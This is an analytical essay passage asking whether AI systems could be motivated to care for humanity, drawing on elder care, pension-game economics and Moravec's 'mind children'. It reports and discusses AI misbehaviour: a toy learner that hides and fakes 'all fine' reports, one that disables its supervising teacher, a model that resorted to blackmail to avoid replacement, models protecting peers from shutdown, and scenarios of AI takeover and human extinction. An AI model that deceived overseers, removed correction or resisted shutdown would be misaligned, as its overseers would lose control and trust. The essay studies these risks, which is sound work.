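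In a harder test, Balogh let the network's internal representations change. He added a second small world, in which the learner answers people. Saying one particular word to someone counts as harmful there, but only drafting it does not. He then trained the network to represent this word and a harmless one more and more alike, so that they would become hard to tell apart. After each proposed update, a program checked whether the part of the network that grants permission could still be adjusted to make every required judgment by a safe margin. If not, the program tried a smaller update or rejected the change.

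Without this protection, two of the three networks came to forbid every action in some situations, and the third permitted the harmful word in 18 situations. The protected networks completed all 270 speech episodes without a harmful word. They completed 486 episodes without avoidable harm, including those in the water world. A request expired in 54 of these 486 episodes, but only because the alternative was poison.

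The totals are less impressive than they sound, because no episode lasted longer than two actions and the 486 episodes came from 162 starting situations, each run with three networks. The care also reduced what the learner earned, to about 23 on average, compared with 69 for a learner without a veto.

Another test failed overall against criteria that Balogh had registered in advance. He considers two of the criteria badly posed, since one required less harm than was possible in the test's world. But one run in five caused a good deal of avoidable harm. The measure counted only immediate consequences, so the learner registered no harm in doing its own task while the water was poisoned and time was running out. The versions that account for later consequences correct this.

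Balogh also tried to corrupt the measure after the upbringing by mixing in a voice that always says everything is fine. If this voice has a share f of the teaching, the score for letting a request expire drifts from 0.2 toward 0.2(1 − f) + f, which reaches the veto threshold of 0.5 when f is 0.375. With a share of 0.4, the guarantee failed after 27 updates. In the runs where it failed, frequent wrong choices appeared only 129 to 535 updates later, once the learner had discovered that the veto no longer blocked them, so someone watching only its behavior would have seen nothing wrong until then.

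The most worrying trial gave the learner a way to hide. Hiding earned a high reward, did nothing for the thirsty person and produced a report that all was fine. A learner whose measure relied on reports hid at almost every step, causing 22 times the unavoidable harm while the reported harm was zero. A learner whose measure tracked the person's actual condition did not hide when hiding would make someone suffer. Human raters usually see only a model's answer, so their position is closer to that of the learner that relied on reports.

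### What the small world leaves out

The guarantees hold only in a world that Balogh has described completely, with a correct model of each action's effects. Even small additions break them. If two people can be thirsty at once, the 27 roles no longer suffice. The learner can safely spend a step on its own task when one request is waiting, but when two are waiting, that step makes it impossible to serve both in time. The old measure then permits unsafe actions. The learner is also given the roles, but a language model would have to work out from someone's words who needs what.

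Balogh raised the learner's reward but didn't measure whether the learner was more capable than its teacher. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about care across a large capability gap, the case Hinton worries about. A more capable learner might find new ways to hide or to interfere with the veto, but both preservation theorems assume that it can't interfere with the veto or the rule that checks its updates.

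That assumption also leaves out Hinton's claim that a caring system won't want to switch off its care. Balogh has no general result on whether the learner would choose to keep the mechanism, but he did study a different switch that disables the teacher during the upbringing. The learner uses it when the reward for helping is less than about 0.82 times the reward for its own task. If thanks are worth 3, for example, the learner uses the switch once the task reward exceeds about 3.7. The measure protects the thirsty people but not the supervisor, so an AI could treat people well and still remove whoever was able to correct it.

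### Raising a language model

In his Gödel Lecture, Hinton gave advice on training real models. News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* reports that he said developers today train a model on everything and then use human feedback to suppress its bad tendencies, which he compared to painting over a rusty car. He wants developers to curate the data so that a model sees no bad behavior until it has learned enough about good behavior to recognize the bad as bad. He also wants companies to put as much effort into making AI kind as into making it intelligent.

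Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) had already set out a similar plan in *From Model Training to Model Raising*. They would teach values from the first piece of training text, hoping to make a model's skills and values hard to separate. They would rewrite the text as the experience of a single narrator, so that *Moby-Dick* becomes a book that "I" am reading today, and a lesson about forestry comes from a kind grandfather who also talks about stewardship. Simple material would come before hard moral cases. The paper contains no experiments. Its argument that early values go deeper rests partly on a comparison with children, but Yudkowsky would say that children already have the machinery for learning values.

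Tice and colleagues found that the effect of their documents about aligned AI survived the later stages of training, which is some evidence from real models for starting early. But values can more easily survive a developer's ordinary training than a deliberate attempt to remove them, which may need only a few hundred examples, as in the experiment that Mossakowski and Grass cite. Aydin and colleagues also cite work from 2024 in which fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) weakened a model's safety even though the users meant no harm. The protections lost in these cases came from the later stages of training, so the results don't refute the claim that values instilled earlier would hold better, but they do show that the kind of care developers add today is easy to undo.

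Rewriting so much text would require another model to act as the teacher. Aydin and colleagues think an ordinary model would do, since nobody would be trying to corrupt it while it worked. But a 2026 study by Cloud and colleagues, summarized by Balogh, found that a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's traits, including misalignment, even when the output is only strings of numbers. A teacher might therefore pass on its flaws through text that contains no trace of them. The effect appeared only when the two models shared a base model or already behaved alike, so a model trained from scratch may be safer.

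A written constitution makes the intended values easier to inspect but doesn't make them binding. Drechsler and Plump (2026) explain in *Formal Raising* that developers use such principles mainly to generate critiques, revisions and preferences, and then train the model on these. This training can strongly discourage a behavior without ruling it out. Drechsler and Plump propose adding rules that a program can check whenever the AI chooses an action. Each rule has a priority. For example, if an attacker asks where someone is hiding, the AI lies because protecting life (priority 100) outranks telling the truth (priority 50).

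Drechsler and Plump's checker has the same weakness as Balogh's veto, because it relies on something else to describe the situation correctly first. In their example, an assistant uses misleading emotional pressure to steer a user toward a decision, and the checker rejects this only if the system has already classified it as manipulation. The checker would therefore not reject flattery that an AI carer had mistaken for encouragement.

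## Supporting the old because one will be old: the pension between generations

Even a son who felt nothing for his parents might have a reason to support them, because he will be old one day too and may need the next generation to support him. State pensions often work this way, with today's workers paying for today's pensioners and expecting later workers to do the same for them. If AI systems had a similar reason to support humanity, it would matter less that they lack attachment.

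### Samuelson's model

In *An exact consumption-loan model of interest*, the economist Paul Samuelson (1958) imagined people who work and later retire in an economy where nothing they produce can be stored. In the simplest version, each person grows 10 units of food when young and none when old. Economists call this an overlapping-generations model because at any time one generation is young and another is old.

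Trade can't solve the problem. An old woman would borrow 4 units from a young man, but she will be dead by the time he needs them back. The people who could feed him in his old age haven't been born yet, so he can't make a deal with them either. Everyone therefore eats 10 units in youth and starves in retirement. If every young person gave 4 units to the old, everyone would eat 6 units in youth and 4 in retirement, which is clearly better. The exchange is even better in a growing population. With three workers for every two retirees, each retiree gets 6 units after giving up 4 in youth.

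The old can buy food from the young with money, which the young accept because they expect the next generation to accept it too. Alternatively, people can agree to support the old. *A modern nyugdíjrendszer kialakulásának két története* (Banyár, 2014) summarizes the argument that a market without money or storage can't provide properly for old age, so people need a social contract, which modern social insurance embodies.

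But a young man does best if he eats all 10 units himself and the next generation feeds him anyway. The old people he didn't feed can't punish him later, because they will be dead.

### Hammond's conditional support

The economist Peter Hammond found a way for selfish people to keep the contract. In the pension game of Hammond (1975), in *Charity*, each generation supports its elders only if those elders supported theirs. Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, give a version with simple payoffs. The players form an endless line. The first player makes no choice, and every later player decides whether to support the one before. A player's earnings depend on that decision and on what the next player does:

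| | The next player supports you | The next player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| You support your predecessor | 50 | 15 |
| You refuse | 70 | 30 |

Refusing earns more whatever the next player does. If players ignored the past, everyone would refuse and earn 30. But suppose each player supports the previous one only if every earlier player gave support. A player who gives support then receives it and earns 50, while one who refuses is refused in turn and earns 30. Economists call this rule a grim trigger because a single refusal ends the support for good.

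A gentler but less stable rule, tit-for-tat, is to copy whatever the previous player did. If your predecessor refused, you are supposed to refuse too, but the next player will then copy you and you will earn 30 instead of 50. A selfish player would rather not punish the refusal, so the threat of punishment isn't credible. Under the grim rule, the next player will refuse anyway, so you lose nothing by punishing.

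More generally, let C be what it costs to support an elder when young, B the benefit of receiving support when old, and δ the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a future benefit is worth now. Under the conditional rule, a person who gives support gains δB − C compared with one who refuses. Support therefore pays if

δB ≥ C

With C = 1, B = 5 and δ = 0.9, the left side is 4.5, so support is easily worthwhile. For a carer that will never become dependent, B is zero, so the left side is zero and support isn't worthwhile however patient the carer is. Such a carer will provide support only if it cares about the dependent or if somebody forces it to, as the law does when it protects a retiree's savings.

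Even if the condition is met, each generation must also trust the next. *The Assurance Problem for Transfers Between Generations* describes the young as supporting the old only if they have this trust, and credits economic and population growth with making pension promises believable. Rapid growth in an AI economy could help in the same way, by making the upkeep of earlier generations a small share of what each new one has.

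In the comparison with AI, humanity has the favorable position of the first player, who receives support without ever having supported anyone. The arrangement depends on whether the later players have a reason to begin giving support and to continue.

### What people do in the pension game

Offerman and colleagues recruited 77 people at Tilburg University to play the game for money. An endless line of players was impossible, so after each choice there was a 90 percent chance that another player would follow. Each person made at most one choice and wrote down a complete strategy.

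Without advice, players gave support in only 5 of 31 choices. A second group, who read an earlier participant's recommendation to use the grim trigger, gave support in 11 of 30. With so few choices, that difference is suggestive at best, but the written strategies differed more clearly. In the first group, 72 percent always refused and only two of 39 people wrote anything like a trigger. In the second, about half made their support depend on earlier choices, though 42 percent still always refused.

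Offerman and colleagues used a computer to arrange each group's strategies in random order a million times. In the group with the recommendation, support started at 37 percent but soon fell to 7 percent, because each refuser set off the grim strategies of later players. Support in the group without the recommendation held steady at 18 percent. In the live game with the recommendation, supporters earned 36 guilders on average and refusers earned 42.50. The next player supported 60 percent of the supporters and 29 percent of the refusers. Given the payoffs above, supporters would have needed support about 76 percent of the time to earn as much as refusers.

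On five occasions, someone who had chosen the grim trigger strategy on paper gave support in the live game when the strategy required refusing it.

A separate experiment also suggests that Hammond's mechanism is not what motivates people. In *Transfers and reciprocity in overlapping generations experiments*, voluntary transfers between generations were fairly high, even among experienced players, but they depended little on whether later generations could see and reward what earlier ones had done. People can evidently support their elders for other reasons. This is good news for human parents, but it offers less support for the hope that self-interest could motivate a carer without affection.

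### Teaching children by example

Hammond's players respond to a threat, but imitation alone can also lead people to support the old. Cox and Stark argue in *Intergenerational Transfers and the Demonstration Effect* that parents who want help in old age can help their own parents while their children are there to see it. If the children learn from the example, they will later do the same. Cox and Stark call this the demonstration effect.

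Caring for a parent benefits the carer later only to the extent that it changes what her own children do. Suppose a woman's children are 30 percent likely to care for her in old age, but 50 percent likely if they see her care for her own mother. With the numbers used earlier, setting that example is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.9 to her, slightly less than the 1 she gives up by helping. She would need some other reason to help, though love could easily make up the difference.

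*Shaping intergenerational relationships* derives two testable predictions from the theory. Support for elders should increase with the giver's own life expectancy, and also when savings earn little. Women live longer than men, so daughters should have a stronger incentive to care for their parents. Daughters do tend to provide more care, but this is weak evidence for the theory because many other things could explain it, from working hours to custom.

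*A causal test of the demonstration effect theory* uses a better comparison, between parents of young boys and parents of young girls. A child's sex is close to chance, so the two groups should be much alike otherwise. If daughters are more likely to become carers, their parents have more to gain from setting an example. In Romanian data, having a young daughter affected parents' contact with the grandparents differently from having a young son. That fits the theory, but grandparents may behave differently toward granddaughters, and contact is not the same as care. The theory also can't fully explain why people look after their parents, because people without children do so too.

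Something like the demonstration effect could occur in AI, since developers may train later models on text that earlier models wrote. Records of a model helping people patiently could make its successors more helpful to people. But that alone would give the earlier model no selfish reason to help. A girl who watches her mother feed her grandmother learns how to treat her mother in old age, while a successor trained on such records learns how to treat people, not earlier models. The earlier model would benefit only if its successor drew the wider lesson that one should look after whoever came before.

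### Supersession in place of old age

AI systems do get replaced, and this might be their equivalent of old age. In *Eigenism* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, writes, "Today's frontier AI is tomorrow's legacy model." He argues that a system that discards its weaker partners endorses the rule by which its own successors may discard it.

The earlier condition can be adapted to this case. Let p be the probability, as the system sees it, that a more capable successor will replace it. Let q be the probability that the successor will treat it according to its record, with support if it supported its predecessors and none if it didn't. Otherwise its record makes no difference. Supporting humanity then pays if

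δpqB ≥ C

With C = 1, B = 5 and δ = 0.9, this becomes 4.5pq ≥ 1, so pq must be at least 0.22. A system that is 90 percent sure of being replaced has a selfish reason to help only if it believes there is at least about a one in four chance that its record will count. A system that puts its chance of replacement at 10 percent has no selfish reason to help, even if its record is certain to count.

These numbers are generous. If caring for humanity costs 3 instead of 1, pq has to reach 0.67, and above a cost of 4.5 no probabilities are high enough. B is the most doubtful term. A retired worker needs food and somewhere to live, but it isn't obvious that a retired model needs anything. If a model doesn't mind what happens to it after retirement, B is zero and the substitute fails.

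Hendrycks expects highly capable systems to mind. On his account, an agent with a pattern of memories, values and relationships u should value outcomes by

S_u = Σ c_u(i) · w(i)

Here w(i) is the wellbeing of entity i, and c_u(i) is how much of the agent's pattern that entity carries, excluding what many others also carry. The sum is over every entity that has wellbeing. On this view, an update that keeps a system's character and memories is growth, which the system would welcome, whereas an update that wipes them destroys the system and then replaces it.

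The pension argument therefore works best when the successor is different enough to leave the old system behind but similar enough to keep its promises. If the successor carries most of the old system's pattern, the old system has in effect grown up rather than retired, and nobody is left needing support. If the successor carries almost none of that pattern, the old system has reason to fear being left behind, but the successor may not have inherited the norm of supporting predecessors.

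Hendrycks also proposes a way to enforce the norm. He imagines a "continuation commons", a pool of archives and computing power that later communities could use to sustain old minds or restore lost ones, both human and artificial. Minds with a bad record would get less. He argues that the penalty would be credible because the community has to ration its resources anyway. Leaving a destructive mind switched off would also save resources, and anyone able to restore a mind could apply the penalty alone and to any degree. Hendrycks wants offenders to have some way back, so that they never feel they have nothing left to lose. That would avoid the worst fault of the grim trigger, under which one refusal does permanent damage. But the scheme requires later minds to have accurate records and to agree broadly on how to judge them, and those minds would also decide whether to continue the scheme.

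### A system that expects no successor

Supersession differs most from aging in that it can stop. A system that expects no successor has p = 0, so it gains nothing by setting a good example.

The damage can spread to earlier models. Suppose everyone knows that model 4 will be the last. Model 4 has no selfish reason to support anyone. Model 3 can foresee that its good record will earn it nothing, so it has no selfish reason to help either, and model 2 can foresee that in turn. Support then fails before model 4 even arrives. Hammond's game avoids this by having no last player, and the Tilburg experiment avoided it by keeping the end uncertain. AI systems might also be uncertain about which of them will be last. But if progress slowed, or a system could work out that it was close to the best possible design, p would drop.

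A capable system may also be able to lower p by preventing its own replacement, whereas a daughter can't avoid growing old. The early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that resorted to blackmail when it faced replacement needed only an email account to do so. B is large only if the system cares what happens to it later, and caring about that also gives it a reason to stay in charge. Such a system will prefer a pension to power only if it can't keep power or has scruples about keeping it.

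Hendrycks thinks this danger is smaller than it looks. A system that identifies with a pattern rather than with one running copy would lose little when that copy shut down. He expects it to resist mainly the permanent shutdown of every connected model, or changes that destroy its character. But the old system would most need a pension in those cases, because its successor would most clearly be a different entity.

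For now, developers decide when to replace an AI model, so the pension argument depends on human control over AI, which the elder-care analogy was supposed to make unnecessary. The argument could still hold without that control if AI systems kept replacing one another, but people would then depend on how those systems judged each other's records.

### Whether humans and old models count as the same class

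Those systems might keep a strict norm of supporting their predecessors but exclude humans from it. A chain in which each model supports earlier models but not people is as self-enforcing as one that includes people. It also requires fewer resources, since storing an old model's weights takes some disk space, while people need farms, hospitals and a breathable atmosphere.

Let q_h be the probability that successors will hold the neglect of humans against a system, and C_h the cost of caring for humans. The selfish case for caring for humans is then

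δpq_hB ≥ C_h

Even if successors always rewarded care for old models, q_h could still be close to zero. If p is 0.9 and q_h is 0.1, the left side is about 0.4, less than half the cost used above.

Hendrycks gives a reason to expect a higher q_h. AI systems will need to trust each other with shared infrastructure and complicated tasks. A system that drops humans once they become weak shows that its commitments depend on the balance of power, and other systems should take that as a warning about how it treats partners. He acknowledges that reputation is rarely an absolute deterrent.

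The warning depends on how closely the cases resemble each other. When farmers replaced their horses with tractors, their farmhands may have worried about their own jobs, but few people concluded that the farmers would stop supporting their aging mothers, because the farmers clearly put horses and mothers in different categories. AI systems might draw a similar line between minds that run on computers and minds that don't. Hendrycks cites research in which models showed greater affinity for systems that shared their traits, and other work in which they acted to protect peer models from shutdown. He offers this as a sign that AI self-interest extends beyond the individual system, but it may extend to other models well before it reaches people.

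His own solution is to build closer ties by giving AI systems long, private histories with particular people, so that the systems would lose part of themselves if they lost those people. He criticizes large general models for relating to hundreds of millions of users in the same shallow way. Closer ties might well make AI systems more likely to count humans as their own. But this approach engineers something very like attachment, and it protects people who have such a history better than it protects everybody else. Someone who had never used an AI system would have to rely on the loyalty of systems attached to other people.

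### What developers promise to retired models

The clearest real precedent is a promise by people rather than by a successor. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of models it used significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences it has about how the company develops and uses future models, though it did not promise to act on them.

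Anthropic gave safety as one of its reasons, because models in tests had sometimes acted badly to avoid being replaced. A model that expects the company to keep its weights may have less reason to fight. But the promise covers well-behaved and badly behaved models alike, so it gives no model a reason to look after anyone. Only treatment that depends on a model's record counts toward q in the condition above. A promise that depended on good behavior would give models an incentive to behave well, but it would also give a model with a bad record more reason to resist retirement.

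The promise may matter more as a record of how people behave. If future systems judge humans partly by how they treated minds that could no longer compete, this is one of the few pieces of evidence available. The promise is rather modest, since the company has agreed only to keep some files and record an interview, and it might one day go bankrupt.

### Shared vulnerability and the treatment of weaker minds

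The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives a reason for care that doesn't depend on a future return. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), he objects that moral philosophers have usually treated the sick and disabled as a separate group. Everyone has been a helpless infant, and most people will be ill, injured or frail at some point. MacIntyre argues that people become capable of independent reasoning only because others looked after them first, and that a good community depends on people giving to others who will never repay them, just as they often received from parents and teachers they can't repay.

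This avoids the problem of the last system, because even a model with no prospect of a successor once depended on the people who built it, and later events cannot change that. Hendrycks adds that humans and AI systems both face losing everything they value, humans through decline and death and AI systems through obsolescence or the loss of their computing power.

But past dependence motivates only an agent that already has some sense of gratitude or fairness. MacIntyre describes how such virtues grow among animals who all have bodies that get hurt and wear out, and who learn the virtues from those who care for them. He doesn't claim that a calculating outsider would adopt them after reading the argument. Training would have to give an AI system the disposition, and shared vulnerability could then help the system see why that disposition applies to humans.

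A related rule is to treat weaker minds as one would want stronger minds to treat oneself. Seneca gave an early version in the first century, in his forty-seventh letter to Lucilius. He advised Roman masters to live with their slaves as they would want their own superiors to live with them, and reminded them that free people had become slaves through misfortune before. This rule depends less on having successors than the pension does. Even a system that will never be replaced can't be sure that it will never meet a stronger mind, perhaps one from another civilization. Hendrycks goes further and suggests that an AI system can't rule out being in a simulation run by future minds to decide whether it deserves more resources.

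These possibilities give an AI only a weak self-interested reason, because a small p needs an enormous B to make up for it. The imagined auditors might also want something different from kindness to humans. The idea doesn't depend on such odds if it is treated as a moral rule, but it then leaves open what counts as good treatment. Seneca, for example, asked masters to talk and dine with their slaves, but not to free them. An AI system might sincerely want a stronger mind to store its weights safely and run them now and then. If it applied the rule literally, it would do the same for people.

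## A dependent that does not die: Moravec's human parents

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected future machines to store people in much this way, and the prospect pleased him. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*, Platt suggested to him that machines would eventually break free and bring about humanity's demise. Moravec said he didn't consider it a demise. He said robots would be a continuation of humanity and "won't mean our extinction any more than a new generation of children" means the extinction of the adults before them.

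His book *Mind Children* (1988) had already cast humanity as the machines' aged parents. People would live off the machines' labor for a time and then fade away, while the machines, like grown children, went off to seek their fortunes.

Moravec wanted the parents to have a pleasant old age first. "We will retire the entire human race," he told Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he described how taxes on companies run entirely by robots would pay for pensions, and how the retirement age would gradually fall until people retired at birth. Human voters' main job would be to protect these benefits.

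In Moravec's scenario, humanity's retirement ends when machines developed in space take over Earth. Companies set up research divisions on asteroids, where taxes are low and sunlight is plentiful. Some parent companies go bankrupt, leaving the machines in their divisions unsupervised, and competition makes these machines increasingly capable. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," Moravec told Platt, though he expected the takeover to be swift and painless.

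### What a family loses when the parents die

When a woman's parents die, humanity carries on through her, her children and everyone else. In Moravec's version the parents are all of humanity, so if they fade away, no humans are left. The robots that replace them would not continue the species as human children do.

Paul Fernhout spent nine months as a visitor to Moravec's laboratory in 1986. A conversation there with a researcher who looked forward to human obsolescence troubled him for years. In *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?*, an essay he wrote around 1992 as a graduate student in ecology and evolution, Fernhout (2008) grants that intelligent machines will start out as something like a child species. But he says the comparison soon breaks down, because individual humans live for at most about 120 years and the species has no such limit. Many species have given rise to a new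 one and then outlasted it.

Moravec could answer that he was not mistaken, because he cared more about the survival of minds and culture than about the survival of a species. *All quotes from Hans Moravec*, organism.earth's page of passages from *Mind Children*, includes his observation that people's genes usually survive them in their relatives while much of what they have learned and thought dies with them. On this view, ordinary children are rather poor heirs, and a machine that remembered a dead woman's ideas in detail might preserve more of her than her son does. Moravec also told Platt that robots were much more likely than biological children to resurrect people.

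This argument has some merit, but it only gives people a reason to want machine heirs as well as human ones. A couple who adopt a second child still care whether the first one lives. The economist Robin Hanson comes closer to denying the difference in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He compares AI systems to descendants who settle in space and argues that people can't have evolved a general hostility toward one kind of descendant relative to another before any of them exist. But a family that moves to Mars doesn't end the families that stay behind, and human children already exist. A parent may object to Moravec's future just because she wants her own children to have grandchildren.

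Humanity could also end without anyone dying early. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine distorted forms of care in their companion essay to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In one, the AI stops people from reproducing, gives the final generation a modestly comfortable life and takes the rest of the universe for itself.

This outcome is a serious problem for the elder-care analogy because it meets the usual standard of filial care. Each person gets comfort and company until a natural death, as a good daughter would provide. Nobody expects her to make sure that her eighty-year-old parents have more children. An AI that learned from families how to treat aging parents, and applied the lesson to all of humanity at once, could therefore follow it faithfully while humanity died out.

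Many people in that last generation would want children and might object, but their wishes could change. A carer that could influence what people want might not have to forbid children. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner at which, according to an AI researcher who was there, the host marveled that he and his guests belonged to the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. He thought they were lucky to be able to upload their consciousness instead. The story is secondhand and gives only one person's view.

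### How long the care would have to last

Suppose the carer has a fixed chance h of giving up each year, whatever happened in the years before. The probability that care lasts for T years is then

S(T) = (1 − h)ᵀ

| Yearly chance that care ends | 10 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.007% | 99.9% | 93% | 50% |

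A son with a 1 percent chance of giving up each year is a reliable carer, because his parents will probably need him for only a decade or so. The same reliability would be nearly useless to humanity, which could need care for far longer. Even 10,000 years is a small part of the time humans have already existed, and an even chance of care lasting that long requires a yearly risk of about 0.007 percent, or one in 14,000.

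The result depends heavily on assuming that the risk is constant and that each year is independent of the others. A lasting commitment would break that assumption. If the risk were 1 percent a year in the first decade and then halved every decade, the probability that care never ended would be about 82 percent. Most of the risk would fall in the first thirty years, and an AI that was still providing care after that would be increasingly safe to rely on.

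People might also be unsure what kind of carer they have. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an AI will never stop caring for them, and a 50 percent chance that it has a 2 percent risk of stopping each year. The risk in the first year is again 1 percent, and the chance of ten years' care is 91 percent, almost the same as before. But the chance of a thousand years' care is now 50 percent instead of 0.004 percent. People can't find out which kind they have from a short trial. Ten years of good care would raise the probability that the AI will never stop caring from 50 to only 55 percent, and a century would raise it to 88 percent.

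Moravec described one way a commitment might last. He expected the machines living in space to divide their minds into a detailed design, which they would change all the time, and a "constitution" of general principles, which they would deliberately leave unquestioned and rarely alter. The constitution could include a principle of looking after humans. But he also expected machines to alter their constitutions slightly now and then, by accident or after long study, and the more effective versions to spread. If a machine changed its constitution once in a thousand years, and one change in ten removed the principle about humans, the yearly risk of losing the principle would be 0.01 percent, and its chance of surviving 10,000 years would be about 37 percent.

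The changes may not be as random as that calculation assumes. If constitutions compete, those that help a machine spread will become more common, and looking after humans probably doesn't help a machine spread much. Moravec thought decency would survive because a good reputation is valuable among beings that live forever and remember everyone. That seems plausible for decency toward partners with something to trade. He also acknowledged that the laws built into companies would matter less once their space divisions changed themselves without direction from human voters.

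A commitment that nothing could alter would remove the risk of drift, but it would also make mistakes permanent. If a daughter wrongly decides that her father can no longer live alone, he may be miserable for several years. An AI that was just as wrong about what people need, and couldn't reconsider, could keep them miserable for thousands of years. But an AI that was able to reconsider could also abandon good care. Both risks matter more the longer the arrangement has to last.

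Calendar years may even be the wrong unit for measuring how long an AI's care would last. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who shared Moravec's enthusiasm for mind children, suggested in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) that they could think a million times faster than people, so half a minute could seem as long to them as a year does to us. If such a mind had a 1 percent chance of giving up care for each human year's worth of thinking, its care would last less than an hour on average. Further thought might not make a system less reliable if it had already settled the question of whether to keep caring. But people have never had to trust a caregiver who could reconsider that question for the equivalent of a million years in a single calendar year.

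### An estate that never passes to the heir

Caring for parents is easier when the carer's sacrifices, including the wait for an inheritance, are temporary. Parents may keep a large house until they die, but then their children usually get it. Humanity's estate is Earth and whatever else people still own or control. Unlike a parent, humanity is not due to die and leave its estate to AI. AI would get it only if humanity gave it away, lost it or became extinct.

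The difference can be put in numbers using the discount factor δ from the pension model, applied here to a single year. If an estate is worth V to an heir who has it now, it is worth VδᵀT years from now, where the exponent is T. By taking it immediately instead of waiting, the heir gains

V(1 − δᵀ)

With δ = 0.97, an heir who takes the estate now instead of waiting ten years gains about 26 percent of its value. If the parents never die, the heir gains all of it, about four times as much. The contrast is greater for a more patient heir with δ = 0.999, who gains only 1 percent by avoiding a ten-year wait but still gains 100 percent if the parents never die. Patience, which makes children more willing to wait for an inheritance, may make an immortal machine care more about one it will never receive.

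Minsky thought that evolution may have settled similar conflicts brutally, through the death of the parents. Natural selection doesn't usually favor genes that keep adults alive longer than their young need them, and it may even favor offspring that don't have to compete with living parents. His example is an octopus that stops eating after it spawns and starves to death. If biologists remove a certain gland, it keeps eating and lives twice as long. Humans live well past the age when they stop having children, but they also eventually die and make room for the next generation.

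In *Intimations of Immortality*, a 2000 article in *Science* on life extension, the philosopher John Harris discussed what would happen if parents didn't die. If treatments let people live for centuries, later generations would have to compete with earlier ones for space, jobs and resources. Harris considered a society that decided how long a reasonable life was and made sure that people died after it to make way for others. He called this "generational cleansing" and thought it would be difficult to justify. He also considered offering the treatment only to people who agreed not to have children.

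Both ideas have counterparts for humanity. An AI might decide that a species which has existed for some 300,000 years has had its fair share of time. Or it might offer everyone alive a very long life on condition that they have no children, which would make them the last generation. This offer would attract many people, and it would save the AI from supporting a growing population. But accidents would slowly reduce humanity's numbers, because no one would be born to replace those who died.

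The argument for making room is weaker here than in Harris's case. Harris's later generations would be short of space because earlier ones occupied it, whereas AI systems could live almost anywhere in the solar system. Another argument for death is that the young have to weed out their elders' worn-out ideas. Minsky heard this argument when he presented his own ideas to audiences, at least three-quarters of whom seemed to think human lives were already long enough. He didn't think it was a good argument if people were approaching their intellectual limits, since new generations would run into the same limits. Machine children weaken the argument further, because they could bring in new ideas without waiting for their parents to die.

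Moravec proposed dividing the property in advance. People who wanted to become something much greater than human would have to give up their pensions, their votes and their right to live on Earth. In return, they would get enough money to set up comfortably in space. This resembles parents who keep the family house and help their children buy houses elsewhere. The arrangement works as long as the children are content with what they have, but in the account Moravec gave Platt, the machines in space eventually came back for Earth.

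### The price of a little sunlight

Whether they would come back depends partly on what Earth is worth to them. Filial care can cost a daughter much of her income, but an AI that controlled the solar system would give up very little by leaving Earth alone. The share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth is the area of Earth's disk divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit:

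πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

R is Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometers, and d is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometers. Earth therefore receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and the machines could collect the rest.

Yudkowsky took up this number in a 2024 essay titled *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He compared it to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of about $170 billion, for $77, the same share of what he owns. Arnault could easily spare the money, but he won't necessarily send it to anyone who asks. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would likewise need a reason to leave a gap in its solar collectors, and that humanity would have nothing to offer in exchange that was worth even this little sunlight.

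Soares had argued more broadly in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI could kill people without hating them. It would only need to have another use for the matter and energy that keep them alive, and not care enough about them to leave those things alone.

Fernhout was more hopeful about indifference. He argued that intelligent machines would have little reason to put effort into exterminating hydra, brainless freshwater animals about five millimeters long. In his worst case, people live in an interstellar machine civilization as cockroaches live in cities, and the machines limit the number of people only because people disrupt things, as rats do when they gnaw through telephone cables. But he acknowledged that even hydra might not survive a total reworking of Earth's waters, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry about projects on that scale. Cockroaches do well in a city because people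 keep it at a temperature that also suits cockroaches, but machines might not need that temperature.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, disagreed in a reply to Soares's essay. He thought an AI takeover could well kill billions of people, but put the probability closer to 50 percent than to 99. He argued that an AI would need to be only very slightly kind to keep humanity alive, because doing so would take so few resources.

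How slight the kindness can be depends on what the AI compares it with. Let V be the value that an AI places on using the Sun's entire output for its own purposes, and K the value it places on humanity's survival. If each bit of sunlight is equally useful to it, the AI will spare Earth when

K > 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × V

An AI that cared about humanity's survival one billionth as much as about everything else would easily meet this condition. Christiano's argument then requires only that K not be zero or extremely close to it. Training on human writing makes that fairly plausible, since people often make small sacrifices for animals and strangers who can do nothing for them.

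Competition wouldn't necessarily undo this. Suppose two rival machine civilizations double in size every year, and one of them sets aside Earth's share of sunlight. After a thousand years, it would be about 0.00003 percent smaller than the other. In Moravec's future, machines eat neighbors that fall behind, but a difference that small should rarely decide which one gets eaten.

But the share would be much larger at the beginning. For a while, an AI that has just taken control would have almost nothing except Earth's materials, factories and power plants, and using them freely could help it expand sooner. A slightly kind AI might also kill people during the struggle for control, when they could still switch it off or build a rival. Leaving Earth its sunlight would also take somewhat more resources than the formula gives, because collectors around the Sun give off heat and the machines would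 have to keep Earth from overheating.

Another difficulty is that the AI might be able to satisfy its concern for humanity with fewer resources. Moravec expected machines to take an interest in people as their ancestors, much as people are interested in the origins of life. He thought they could act on that interest by simulating human civilization down to the atom. He told Platt that this would take very little of their resources, and that they could use data compression to leave out "the redundant stuff that isn't important". A passage from his next book, printed with Blair's interview, describes whole biospheres living on as memories in powerful minds, unaware that anything has changed.

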